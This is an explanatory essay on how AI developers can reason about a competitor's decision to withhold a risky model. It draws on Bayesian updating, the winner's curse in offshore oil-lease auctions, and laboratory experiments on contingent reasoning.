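# What AI developers can and do infer when their competitors hold back a risky release

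## What a competitor's decision to hold back can reveal

AI developers decide whether to let outsiders use each new model, and on what terms. Some models pose risks well beyond the developer and its customers. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help both the engineers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them. Often several developers could release similar models at about the same time. Each runs its own tests and knows something about what the others have done.

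A laboratory's tests might suggest that releasing a model would do more good than harm, but its managers then learn that a competitor has had a comparable model for months and has not released it. The competitor may know of a danger that the laboratory missed, perhaps because it ran a test that the laboratory did not. It may also have held back for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a shortage of computers to serve customers. How far the managers should revise their view depends on how likely each explanation is.

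Economists developed the vocabulary for this problem by studying auctions. A private signal is imperfect evidence about a release's value that only one decision-maker has, in this case mainly the results of a laboratory's own tests. A common value is the same for everyone, but nobody knows it exactly. The standard example, which appears in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), is a lease to drill for oil in an unexplored area. The amount of oil is the same whoever drills. Each company pays for its own geological survey, and the surveys have different errors, so a company that saw a rival's results would probably revise its estimate.

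A private value, by contrast, depends on the bidder's own tastes or costs. One collector's dislike of a painting is no evidence of how much another will enjoy it. Most auctions involve both kinds of value, and so do AI releases. The damage attackers could do with a flaw-finding model is close to a common value, because the victims suffer alike whichever company supplied the tool, although one company's safeguards may block a misuse that gets past another's. The revenue from a release and the risk of lawsuits differ from firm to firm. A competitor's restraint is therefore evidence about the damage only to the extent that fear of the damage drove the decision.

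### Kinds of release

Release means making a model, its weights or a research finding available outside the organisation that made it. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and powerful enough computers can run the model. Restraint means choosing not to release something one could release, or releasing it only to selected users.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Outsiders who use a programming interface send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines, while open weights let them download the model itself, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates open-weight models from open-source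 ones, because most developers who publish weights don't release their training code and data.

The important difference between ways of releasing a risky model is whether the developer can undo the release. A company that runs the model on its own machines can tighten the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy, alter and redistribute the model without the developer seeing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes staged release as a way to open access gradually and watch what users do at each step. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has more reason to find out why a competitor held back, since waiting delays the release but a mistaken release can't be undone.

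Restricted access means releasing a model only to vetted users. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a limited set of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, for defensive security work. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its published account of the model's testing, that the "large increase in capabilities" had led it not to make the model generally available. Because Anthropic withheld the model from the public but still released it to partners, a rival planning to publish weights had more to learn from the decision than one planning its own vetted programme.

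A developer's decision to hold back can also be temporary. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on June 9, with safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's decision to hold back in April was therefore evidence about a general release at that time without those safeguards, and much weaker evidence about a general release with them.

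### How much restraint should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose the laboratory begins with a 50% chance that release would be harmful on balance. A competitor has tested a similar model. Such a competitor refrains in 80% of the cases where release would be harmful and in 30% of the cases where it would be harmless, because tests sometimes raise false alarms. Now picture 200 of these situations, half of them harmful. The competitor refrains in 80 of the harmful ones and 30 of the harmless ones, which makes 110. A laboratory that sees restraint is in one of those 110 situations, and 80 of them, about 73%, are harmful. In symbols, where the vertical bar stands for "given":

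P(harmful | restraint) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

The competitor releases in 20 of the harmful situations and 70 of the harmless ones, so a release would have lowered the estimated chance of harm to about 22%.

Now suppose that half of all competitors would refrain whatever their tests showed, perhaps because they don't want to sell this sort of model, while the other half behave as before. Competitors now refrain in 90 of the 100 harmful situations (50 from the half who always refrain, 40 from the rest) and in 65 of the 100 harmless ones (50 plus 15). Of these 155 cases, 90 are harmful, or about 58%. The laboratory has seen the same conduct, but its estimate rises by 8 percentage points instead of 23. The size of the change depends on how much more often competitors refrain when release is harmful than when it is harmless, so a laboratory learns very little from the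 restraint of a rival that nearly always refrains.

The laboratory in the opening example had favourable test results, so its own estimate of the chance of harm might be 25%. If one competitor holds back, that estimate rises to 47% under the first set of assumptions and 32% under the second. If the loss from a harmful release would be twice the gain from a harmless one, release is worthwhile on average only when the chance of harm is below one third. The laboratory should therefore hold back under the first set of assumptions and release under the second.

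Several competitors holding back can be stronger evidence of harm than one. If the chance of harm again starts at 50% and the 80% and 30% rates apply to both competitors, two who each held back based on their own independent tests would raise it to about 88%. If the second merely copied the first, it would stay at 73%. A laboratory has to guess these rates for a real rival from what it knows of the rival's testing and business.

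A public explanation from the rival would make the guess easier, but a company that announces it is withholding a dangerous model also discloses that it has built one. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a hazard and a competitor that then chooses whether to speed up its research. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of projects with a dangerous finding have reached an advanced stage, against 10% of the others. A competitor that saw a dangerous finding picked at random would accept that the hazard was real and still gain by accelerating, because the prize for catching an advanced rival outweighs the added risk. Ding's competitor is choosing how fast to do research, not whether to release a model. Still, an announcement that a model is being withheld could convince a laboratory both that release is dangerous and that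 it is falling behind, giving it reasons to hold back and reasons to release.

### Restraint seen, restraint imagined, and silence

A laboratory must often decide before it knows what its competitors will do, like a bidder in a sealed-bid auction. In an English auction, where the price rises in open bidding, participants can revise their estimates as they watch rivals drop out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that bidders in a sealed-bid auction cannot learn this way. They have to allow in advance for the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder to have overestimated the value of something worth the same to every bidder.

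Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, applied this reasoning to groups whose members want only the common good and can each act alone. Such groups tend to act too often. They argue that a rational member asks, in effect, what it would mean to be the only one willing to act. This question matters because one laboratory's choice settles the outcome only if all the others refrain. If another laboratory is going to release the same thing anyway, the choice changes little. So a laboratory that puts the chance of harm at 25%, and has one competitor of the first kind, should decide as though the figure were 47%, even though it has not yet heard what the competitor decided.

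In theory this is the same calculation as before, but people find it harder. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) reviews experiments on auctions, committee votes, asset markets and contributions to public goods. In all four settings, participants came closer to the rational choice when they could observe what others had done than when they had to imagine it.

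Silence is more ambiguous than either, because a company that has announced nothing may have nothing to release. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) outlines an economic argument that silence is nevertheless bad news. In this argument, the firm with the most favourable information discloses it, the audience thinks less of those that stayed quiet, and the next-best firm then has a reason to disclose, and so on until every firm has done so. The argument fails when some firms have no information and cannot prove it, because firms with sufficiently bad news can then hide among them, as *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out. If there is an even chance that a silent AI competitor has no comparable model, and that chance is unrelated to the danger, its silence raises the estimate of danger from 50% to only 58%, the same as if half of all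 competitors held back regardless.

Outsiders have good reason to be unsure how capable each laboratory's unreleased models are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited unnamed sources who said both companies held models far more powerful than any they had released. The economic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also includes a gap between internal and released capabilities, and rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag. The most advanced developers may also be the least likely to disclose dangerous findings. In one version of Ding's example, 18% of advanced laboratories with such a finding publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, because the leaders lose more when a rival tries to catch up.

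Even developers that lack the capability can provide evidence about the risk, though. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some agents cannot act only because they earlier judged the project a bad idea and stopped developing the means. A laboratory that abandoned a line of research as too dangerous has given the same kind of evidence as one that finished the model and withheld it, but outsiders cannot tell it apart from a laboratory that never thought of the idea.

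### What would show that a decision-maker drew the inference

The inferences described so far are those a rational decision-maker should draw, but companies and researchers may well infer less than they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which many people were not sceptical enough about information that others had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

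Three kinds of evidence can show that someone revised their beliefs because a competitor held back: a changed estimate, a changed decision or a stated reason. A changed estimate is the most direct. Jin and her co-authors could compare beliefs with actions because they collected both. For a company, one would need its written risk assessments from before and after it learned of the rival's choice. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends a release memorandum that would preserve part of this record: the probabilities assumed, the evidence for them and the events that should reopen the decision. Those events include the appearance of new foreign weights, meaning a release by someone else, but not a rival's decision to hold back.

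Changed decisions are easier to observe but harder to interpret. In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Such a firm would stop when a rival did because it would no longer be left behind, even if it had learned nothing new about the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some behavioural support. Participants' unsafe choices varied with their position in the race and their rivals' past play, and after accounting for both, their measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict those choices. Dates can mislead too, so to tell whether a warning made a competitor speed up, Ding advises comparing its actions with the schedule it already had and separating new capability work from wider access for defenders. An unchanged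 decision also proves little, since the laboratory that moved from 25% to 32% was right to release anyway.

A company's stated reason for a decision can link that decision to a rival's conduct. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That was a response to a rival's progress, and the equivalent for restraint would be a company writing that it held a model back because another company had done so. But companies choose their public reasons with customers and regulators in mind, so a statement is stronger evidence when internal records from the time support it.

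Oil companies bidding for offshore leases had to infer what their competitors' restraint meant long before AI developers did, and transplant surgeons make a similar inference when they consider a kidney that other hospitals have refused. The AI cases include GPT-2, the image generators and chatbots of 2022, and Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-2 was a text generator whose full version OpenAI at first withheld in 2019, and students set out to rebuild it. Two other cases concern findings: the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, which its makers published in 2018, and the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026.

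## Oil companies bidding for offshore leases

The United States government has auctioned rights to drill for oil and gas in federal waters since 1954, mostly in the Gulf of Mexico. It divides the seabed into tracts of up to nine square miles and offers many of them on the same day. Companies submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder on a tract usually gets the lease. The winner pays its bid at once and later pays a share of any revenue, which was one sixth in the early decades. Most of the early sales were of "wildcat" tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled. Before the sale, companies could survey the rock beneath these tracts with sound waves but could not drill a well.

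Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, describe how companies prepared to bid. Typically six of them shared the $12 million cost of surveying about fifty tracts. Each company then interpreted the data for itself, rejected at least half of the tracts and studied the rest more closely. Their conclusions differed widely, and the second-highest bid on a tract averaged only about 56% of the highest. So the winning company had often outbid rivals who had seen much the same evidence but judged the tract less promising.

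### Atlantic Refining's expensive success

In the early 1960s the oil company Atlantic Refining bought virtually everything it had bid on at a Gulf sale, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* recounts what happened next, based on the recollections of Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department. Management asked the department for a better way to bid. Bill Campbell, who was given the task, started from Lawrence Friedman's doctoral work, which suggested bidding less than one's estimate, and cut the next bids by about 30%. But the geologists had also lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, and the geophysicists had lowered their estimates of the size of the deposits. Each group was correcting for the same overbidding without knowing about the others, and the company bought nothing.

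Campbell and a colleague, Bob Clapp, then simulated the bidding on a computer, with 20,000 trials. Capen took over Campbell's part in 1965. From 1967 the company, by then called Atlantic Richfield, used the results in its offshore bids. The advice was to bid about 30% of the company's estimate of a tract's value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty.

In "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", the 1971 paper that introduced the phrase "winner's curse", Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that the industry had earned less in the Gulf than it would have at the local credit union. They explained that even if a company's estimates are right on average over all the tracts it bids on, it tends to win the ones it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. "On Competitive Bidding" later supported this claim with a mathematical model and showed that it holds much more generally.

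The three engineers thought the problem went beyond auctions. They suggested that a buyer often gets the chance to buy a property because someone else has already looked at it and turned it down. A sober buyer should then ask, "Was he right? Or am I right?" An AI lab whose competitor has withheld a similar model has to ask the same question.

### The arithmetic of winning

Suppose a tract is worth $100 million to whoever wins it, although nobody knows this. Each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $20 million too low and $20 million too high, and the errors are independent. Any single estimate is then right on average, but the highest of several is not. If there are n companies, their estimates divide the $40 million range into n + 1 gaps of equal average width, and the highest estimate lies one gap below the top. In millions of dollars, its average error is

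20 − 40 / (n + 1)

In this example, the highest estimate exceeds the lease's true value by an average of $6.7 million with two bidders, $13.3 million with five and $16.4 million with ten. If every company bid $5 million below its estimate to leave a profit, the winner would lose an average of $1.7 million with two bidders and $11.4 million with ten.

A rational company instead considers what it would believe about the tract's value if it won. Suppose it estimates the value at $110 million, has four rivals and knows nothing else about the tract. Assuming that companies with higher estimates bid more, winning would mean that $110 million was the highest of five estimates. Such an estimate is $13.3 million too high on average, so the tract would be worth about $96.7 million. The company has to bid less than that to make a profit.

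How far below its estimate a company should bid depends on how its rivals bid. In this example, if every company bids $20 million below its own estimate, none can gain by changing its own bid. The company with the $110 million estimate therefore bids $90 million. If it bid $1 million more, it would pay the extra million in the one auction in five that it would have won anyway, an average cost of $200,000 per auction. It would also win about another 2.5% of all auctions. The tracts it gained would be worth an average of $8 million more than its bid, which adds $200,000 per auction on average and only offsets the extra cost. Economists call this deliberate gap between estimate and bid "shading".

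| Bidders | Average highest estimate ($ million) | Average winning bid ($ million) | Winner's average profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 106.7 | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 113.3 | 93.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 116.4 | 96.4 | 3.6 |

The winner in every row has overestimated the tract but still makes money on average. A fully rational bidder avoids the winner's curse because its bid already allows for what winning would reveal, though it will sometimes lose money on a particular tract.

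The $20 million deduction combines a correction for overestimation with a profit margin. Having more rivals makes the correction larger, but the added competition makes the margin smaller. The two effects happen to cancel exactly here, but in other auctions a rational company might bid either more or less when it faces more rivals. A laboratory can make a similar correction by demanding more favourable test results before it releases a model, since it has no bid to lower. It should demand more favourable results when more independent competitors have tested similar models and held back.

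### Common and private values together

In the 1960s and 1970s, the economist Robert Wilson worked out how rational companies would bid for something of unknown common value. He showed that, under certain conditions, the winning bid approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows, even though no bidder knows that value. In the example above, with a very large number of companies, the highest estimate approaches $120 million and the winning bid approaches the true value of $100 million.

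Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber (1982) built a more general model, in which an object's value to a bidder can depend partly on facts common to everyone and partly on the bidder's own circumstances. They assumed that the bidders' information is "affiliated", which means roughly that a high estimate by one bidder makes high estimates by the others more likely. When similar bidders know how many rivals they have, there is only one equilibrium in which they all follow the same bidding rule. In that equilibrium a higher estimate always leads to a higher bid, so the winner can infer that every rival had a lower estimate. Milgrom and Weber also showed that an open auction with rising prices earns the seller at least as much on average as sealed bids do, because bidders who watch rivals drop out have less reason to be cautious.

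A low bid is poor evidence about a tract's oil if it reflects the bidder's own circumstances. A company with unusually high drilling costs, for example, would bid little even for a rich tract. Hendricks and colleagues argue that such differences were minor offshore. An exploratory well cost roughly $1 million and a survey less, and costs did not vary enough between companies to explain the gap between the average highest bid, over $6 million, and the average second bid, about $3 million. They also calculated that if values were purely private, the bids would imply profits of around $20 million a tract, which is implausible when a company could prepare a bid for hundreds of thousands of dollars. AI laboratories probably differ more in their commercial positions than oil companies did in their drilling costs. If so, an AI competitor's restraint is weaker evidence than a low bid for a lease.

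### When nobody knows how many rivals there are

The arithmetic so far assumes a known number of bidders, but *A Model for the Distribution of the Number of Bids* points out that some offshore leases drew over a dozen bids and many drew none. Companies employed scouts who could see which rivals were surveying an area but could not tell which tracts those rivals had rejected. Companies often paid to survey tracts they had already rejected, to disguise which ones interested them.

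This uncertainty changes what a company should infer from winning. Lauermann and Speit (2023), in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*, analyse an auction in which the number of rivals is random and independent of the object's value. Assume again that higher estimates lead to higher bids. A bidder with the lowest possible estimate can win only if it has no rivals, which is no evidence about the value. A bidder with the highest possible estimate wins whatever its rivals think, so it also learns nothing from winning. Winning is the worst news for bidders with middling estimates, who have probably beaten rivals with lower ones.

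In one of their examples, the object is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and a bidder expects five rivals on average. A bidder who wins with neutral evidence should lower their estimate of the chance that the object is worth 1 from 50% to about 35%. If their evidence were at either extreme, winning would not change the estimate.

When bidders expect many rivals, this pattern means that higher estimates don't always lead to higher bids. Bidders with quite different low estimates make almost the same bid, so an observer can learn less from each bid. Lauermann and Speit also describe a "bounce auction", in which the price first falls and then rises until someone agrees to pay it. Bidders are willing to pay more late in such an auction because, after so long without a sale, the most likely explanation is that there are no other bidders.

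The conclusion depends on why rivals are absent. In the model of Hendricks and colleagues, a company pays for a detailed study of a tract only if its first look was encouraging. Some of the absent companies were therefore discouraged by their first look, so for a given number of companies interested in the area, having few serious bidders is bad news about the tract. The reason for a rival's absence also matters in AI, where a silent rival may have abandoned a model as too dangerous or may never have tried to build one.

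### Whether companies allowed for the curse

Offshore leases are unusually good for testing these ideas because the government records both bids and production. Economists can estimate what each tract turned out to be worth (revenue minus drilling costs and royalties) and compare that with what companies bid.

In *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) studied 1,200 tracts on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) sold between 1954 and 1969. Winners earned an average profit of $1.63 million a tract in 1972 prices. If every bid had won at the price offered, the average would have been $3.76 million. Companies thus did markedly worse on the tracts they won than they would have done on all the tracts they bid on, as the theory predicts.

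The three economists also calculated how much each company would have earned if it had scaled all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Most would have done better by bidding less. Standard Oil of California could have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million by bidding 30% of what it actually bid. These calculations use hindsight, and for a few companies the best scale depended on one or two tracts. Texaco, which lost $374 million on its bids, would have lost money on average even if it had won every tract it bid on.

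On wildcat tracts with seven or more bidders, winners lost money on average. The winner's curse could explain this, but a rational company that doesn't know how many rivals it has will also tend to lose money on crowded tracts and make it back on tracts with few bidders. In the earlier example, a company that prepares for five bidders makes a correction that is $3.0 million too small if there are ten, and $6.7 million too large if there are only two.

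To get around this problem, Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter sorted 1,260 wildcat tracts by the number of potential bidders, meaning large companies that had shown an interest in the neighbourhood, which a bidder could know in advance. They then compared all the tracts that received a bid of a given size with those on which a bid of that size won. The tracts in the second group were worth less on average, by $2.73 million in 1982 prices where there were up to six potential bidders and by $6.13 million where there were more. Winning was therefore a sign that a tract was worth less, and the difference was large compared with the average winning bid of $6.2 million.

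If companies had ignored this bad news, their profits should have been much lower on the more competitive tracts, but average profits were about the same on both kinds. The researchers also tested and rejected a model of "myopic" companies that ignore what winning reveals. On the more competitive tracts, most bids fitted the rational model, apart from the very low and very high ones. On the less competitive tracts, companies tended to overestimate values and bid too much, and Texaco again failed to allow for the curse. The large companies as a group therefore drew the inference, but some individual companies did not, and companies sometimes misjudged its size.

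Another set of leases is closer to the case of an AI laboratory with a better-informed competitor. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, studied 114 tracts sold between 1959 and 1969 next to tracts that were already leased. The companies holding the neighbouring leases had drilled there, while outsiders had to rely on surveys and whatever production they could observe. The neighbours' profits were about 44% of the value of the tracts, while outsiders made roughly no profit.

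Outsiders lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid and made money on tracts where a neighbour bid but lost. The tracts that neighbours passed over turned out to be worth roughly nothing, even before subtracting the price of the lease. A neighbour's decision not to bid was therefore very bad news, but the bids were sealed, so an outsider learned of it only after committing its own money. Outsiders seem to have allowed for this in advance, bidding cautiously enough that their gains on some tracts offset their losses on others. Staying away altogether would not have been rational, because neighbours could then have offered the minimum price and an outsider could have made a profit by bidding slightly more.

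Outsiders could infer more from neighbours' bidding than neighbours could from theirs. Whether outsiders bid did not affect how much neighbours earned, which suggests that the outsiders knew little that the neighbours did not. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should take more notice when a competitor with more thorough tests holds back than when one with only public information does.

However, some neighbours may have stayed out even though they thought very highly of the tract. Seventy-four of the tracts had more than one neighbouring company, but more than one neighbour bid on fewer than a quarter of these. Hendricks and Porter think that neighbours coordinated and put in a single serious bid.

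The government publishes the losing bids after each sale, so companies can see how little their rivals offered. Anh Nguyen, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how winners used this information in sales from 2000 to 2019. Miller reports in *Offshore Oil Lease Revenue Increases Through Strategic Bid Concealment, Study Finds* that a 1% higher average losing bid raised the chance that the winner would explore the tract by 0.035 percentage points. This effect is modest compared with the 24.5% of leased tracts that companies explored, but it is evidence that winners changed their plans in response to their rivals' opinions. Nguyen estimated that keeping losing bids secret would raise exploration by 0.4 percentage points on average.

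### The dispute over early returns

Capen and his colleagues believed that the industry had done badly in the Gulf. But Haile, Hendricks and Porter (2010), in *Recent U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Lease Bidding*, found that leases sold from 1954 to 1972 made a profit for the companies overall, although the government captured most of the value.

Part of the disagreement comes from how profit was measured. The economists counted a lease as profitable if it earned more than 5% a year after inflation, but an oil company would normally expect more than that from a risky investment. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also left out overheads, including the cost of surveys before the sale, which makes returns look better. But the economists valued oil at its price on the day of the sale, so the profits they calculated do not include gains from the price rises of the 1970s. Capen's group was writing in 1971,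 when many of the leases still had years of production ahead of them.

Low returns would not prove that companies had made a mistake. *Bidding and production relationships for federal OCS leases* (1973), from the US Geological Survey, found that the leases with the most and highest bids tended to produce more revenue, but less revenue for each dollar bid. Competition alone can produce this pattern, even when every company bids rationally. In the worked example, the winner's profit falls from $13.3 million to $3.6 million as the number of bidders rises from two to ten. Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter's comparison of bids with realised values is better evidence. It suggests that the winner's curse was a real danger, but that most large companies had learned to allow for it, at least in part, by 1970.

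The clearest losses came later, when companies bid very high for leases in 1980–82 and lost heavily. Haile and his co-authors think inflated expectations about oil prices probably explain much of this. Bidding lower to allow for the winner's curse protects a company against its own errors, because its rivals are unlikely to have made the same ones. It helps little when every company relies on the same wrong forecast, because the rivals' bids will be too high as well. AI laboratories that all use the same safety test could likewise all make the same mistake.

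### How companies learned

Several things helped oil companies learn about the winner's curse. The government held lease sales repeatedly and announced every bid, so a winner knew that day how far it had outbid everyone else. Drilling and production eventually showed what a tract was worth. Enough money was at stake to justify hiring specialists. Capen recalled one sale at which the bidding strategy saved Atlantic Richfield about $300 million.

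Companies learned slowly. Capen said the results of a sale often took five to ten years to become clear, and by then the managers responsible had moved on or been promoted. Many managers disliked low bids because they wanted to win leases. In the records that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau examined, companies did not improve steadily with experience. Relative to profits on tracts with few bidders, profits on tracts with many were worse in the later sales. The three suggest that good returns from cautious early bids may have encouraged companies to bid too aggressively in the late 1960s. Quicker feedback might have helped, and economists have since run laboratory auctions in which bidders see their results within minutes.

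Atlantic Richfield also had a reason to teach its competitors. Some of its lawyers and managers wanted to keep the method secret, but the head of research, who called publication "legalized collusion", saw that the industry would pay the government less if every company lowered its bids.

An AI lab deciding whether to publish a model's weights has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than oil companies bidding for leases did. An oil company that lost an auction could learn from the winner's drilling whether its own low estimate had been right. If every lab holds a model back, none of them finds out how much harm releasing it would have done.

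## Experiments on whether people draw the right inference from winning

Records of oil lease sales contain bids and profits but not what the bidders believed. Economists can learn more about beliefs in a laboratory, where they choose the object's value, control what each bidder knows and change one feature of the auction at a time. Many people in these experiments fail to allow for what winning reveals, and later experiments partly explain why.

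### Jars of coins and a company for sale

In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and piles of paper clips to 419 MBA students at Boston University. Each of 12 classes bid on four objects, such as 800 pennies or 160 nickels. Every object was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. The highest bidder paid their bid and received the $8. Students also wrote down their best guess of each object's value, with a $2 prize for the closest.

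The guesses averaged only $5.13, which should have protected the students from overpaying, but the winning bid averaged $10.01, a loss of $2.01. A few very high bids raised this average, but the winning bid was over $9 in 23 of the 48 auctions.

The researchers told the students how many people were bidding, from 4 to 26. A rational bidder allows for a larger overestimate when there are more rivals, but the number of rivals had no significant effect on what students bid. The students also allowed little for their own uncertainty, bidding only about three cents less when their range of plausible values was a dollar wider.

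Samuelson and Bazerman described a second task in 1985, in which the participant tries to buy a company. In the usual version, as Charness and Levin explain in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009), the company is worth some whole number from 0 to 100 to its owner, each equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the number, and the owner accepts any bid that equals or exceeds it.

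Suppose the buyer bids 60. The owner accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less to them, so the companies the buyer gets are worth 30 to their owners on average and 45 to the buyer. The buyer therefore loses 15 on average when the owner accepts. Any accepted bid up to 100 likewise loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best bid is zero. Yet people typically bid between 50 and 75. Many explain that the average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to them, so a bid of about 65 benefits both sides, but they forget that owners of companies worth more than the bid will refuse.

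### Group size and experience

Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, ran repeated auctions with students who had bid in earlier sessions. The students made money in groups of three or four but lost money on average in groups of six or seven. They had learned to bid somewhat below their estimates, but they did not lower their bids further in the larger groups, where a large overestimate was more likely.

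In some auctions, Kagel and Levin announced the lowest of the bidders' private estimates. In theory, this should raise the average price, because better-informed bidders can bid less cautiously. It did raise the price in small groups, but it lowered the price in large groups because bidders realised that their own estimates were too high. They could have corrected this mistake without the announcement by considering what winning would imply about their estimates.

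*A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) tested students and construction executives. Participants offered to do a job whose cost nobody knew, and the lowest offer won. The winner was therefore likely to be whoever had most underestimated the cost. The executives bid for contracts for a living, but they suffered from the winner's curse much as the students did. One explanation is that they had learned rules that worked in their own trade without learning the general principle.

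Other evidence fits this explanation. Harrison and List (2007), in *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, found that experienced traders mostly avoided the winner's curse in familiar roles but often suffered it in unfamiliar ones. Charness and Levin conclude from the earlier experiments that people learn very slowly and that what they learn applies only to the situation where they learned it.

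### Ignoring what others know

Eyster and Rabin (2005) modeled the mistake mathematically in *Cursed Equilibrium*. In a cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often the others will take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on the others' private signals. The parameter χ (chi) measures the size of the mistake, from 0 for a fully rational player to 1 for a "fully cursed" player, who treats other people's actions as unrelated to what they know.

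Take the laboratory from earlier whose own tests put the chance of harm at 25%. Its competitor holds back in 80% of harmful cases and 30% of harmless ones. Over all cases the competitor therefore holds back 42.5% of the time (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30%). A partly cursed laboratory uses a mixture of the true rate and this overall rate:

believed P(restraint | harmful) = χ × 42.5% + (1 − χ) × 80%

and similarly for harmless cases, with 30% in place of 80%. With χ = 1, both rates are 42.5%. The laboratory then believes that its competitor is equally likely to hold back whether or not release is harmful, so it learns nothing from the competitor's restraint and stays at 25%. With χ = 0 it reaches the correct figure of 47%. With χ = ½ the two rates are 61.25% and 36.25%, and Bayes' rule gives 36%. In general:

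estimated chance of harm = χ × 25% + (1 − χ) × 47%

If release is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below one third, a laboratory with χ above about 0.62 will release when it should not.

### The error without opponents

Charness and Levin tested whether the mistake depends on another person being involved. They replaced the company's owner with 100 cards, shown face down on a computer screen, with values from 0 to 99. The participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. Otherwise nothing happened. The arithmetic is almost the same as in the takeover task, but there is no owner whose knowledge the participant could overlook.

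People still overbid in this experiment and its variations, which had 388 participants in total. When the values ran from 0 to 99, average bids ranged from about 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. Cursed equilibrium predicts a bid of 37.5 in the takeover task for a fully cursed buyer, who believes that any company whose owner accepts is worth 75 on average. That is close to what people bid, but the theory's explanation doesn't apply to this experiment, because nobody else was making a decision.

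In a simpler version, half of the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. The only sensible bids are 0, which guarantees no loss, and 99, which has an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Even a fully cursed player would bid 0. But Esponda and Vespa (2012) report in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that about half of Charness and Levin's participants chose the high bid in this version.

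Charness and Levin then offered 86 other people a choice between lotteries that matched the possible bids, with the gains, losses and chances written out. About 80% chose correctly. Most people could recognise a bad gamble once someone had spelled it out, but they found it hard to work out for themselves what would be true if their bid succeeded. Economists call this "contingent reasoning", which means working out what follows if a particular event happens.

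### Imagining a choice and seeing it

Esponda and Vespa separated two skills that a bidder needs: imagining the decisive case and working out what other people's choices in that case reveal. Each participant voted with two computerised partners. The computer drew a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls, and the participant earned $2 if the majority voted for the ball's colour. The participant knew the mix of balls in the jar but not which ball had been drawn. Both partners could see the ball, and they voted red if it was red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a known probability and otherwise voted red.

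The participant's vote matters only when the partners disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. So the participant should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. The researchers told participants the partners' rules in full, and the solution requires almost no arithmetic.

When participants had to vote without seeing the partners' votes and received no feedback, 79% failed to adopt the right strategy. Detailed feedback after every round reduced this to 50%. In another version, participants saw the partners' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. Esponda and Vespa then asked those who had succeeded to solve the original problem, with the votes hidden, and 79% of them failed. Although they could interpret a split vote when they saw one, they did not think to imagine one when the votes were hidden.

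Hints did little to help. In the first version, the researchers asked participants how likely the ball was to be blue if the partners disagreed. Half of the 76 people who had been voting wrongly answered correctly, but only one of the 76 then began to vote correctly. A written explanation of why blue was the best vote worked better, raising the share voting correctly from 28% to 57% among those who had received no feedback.

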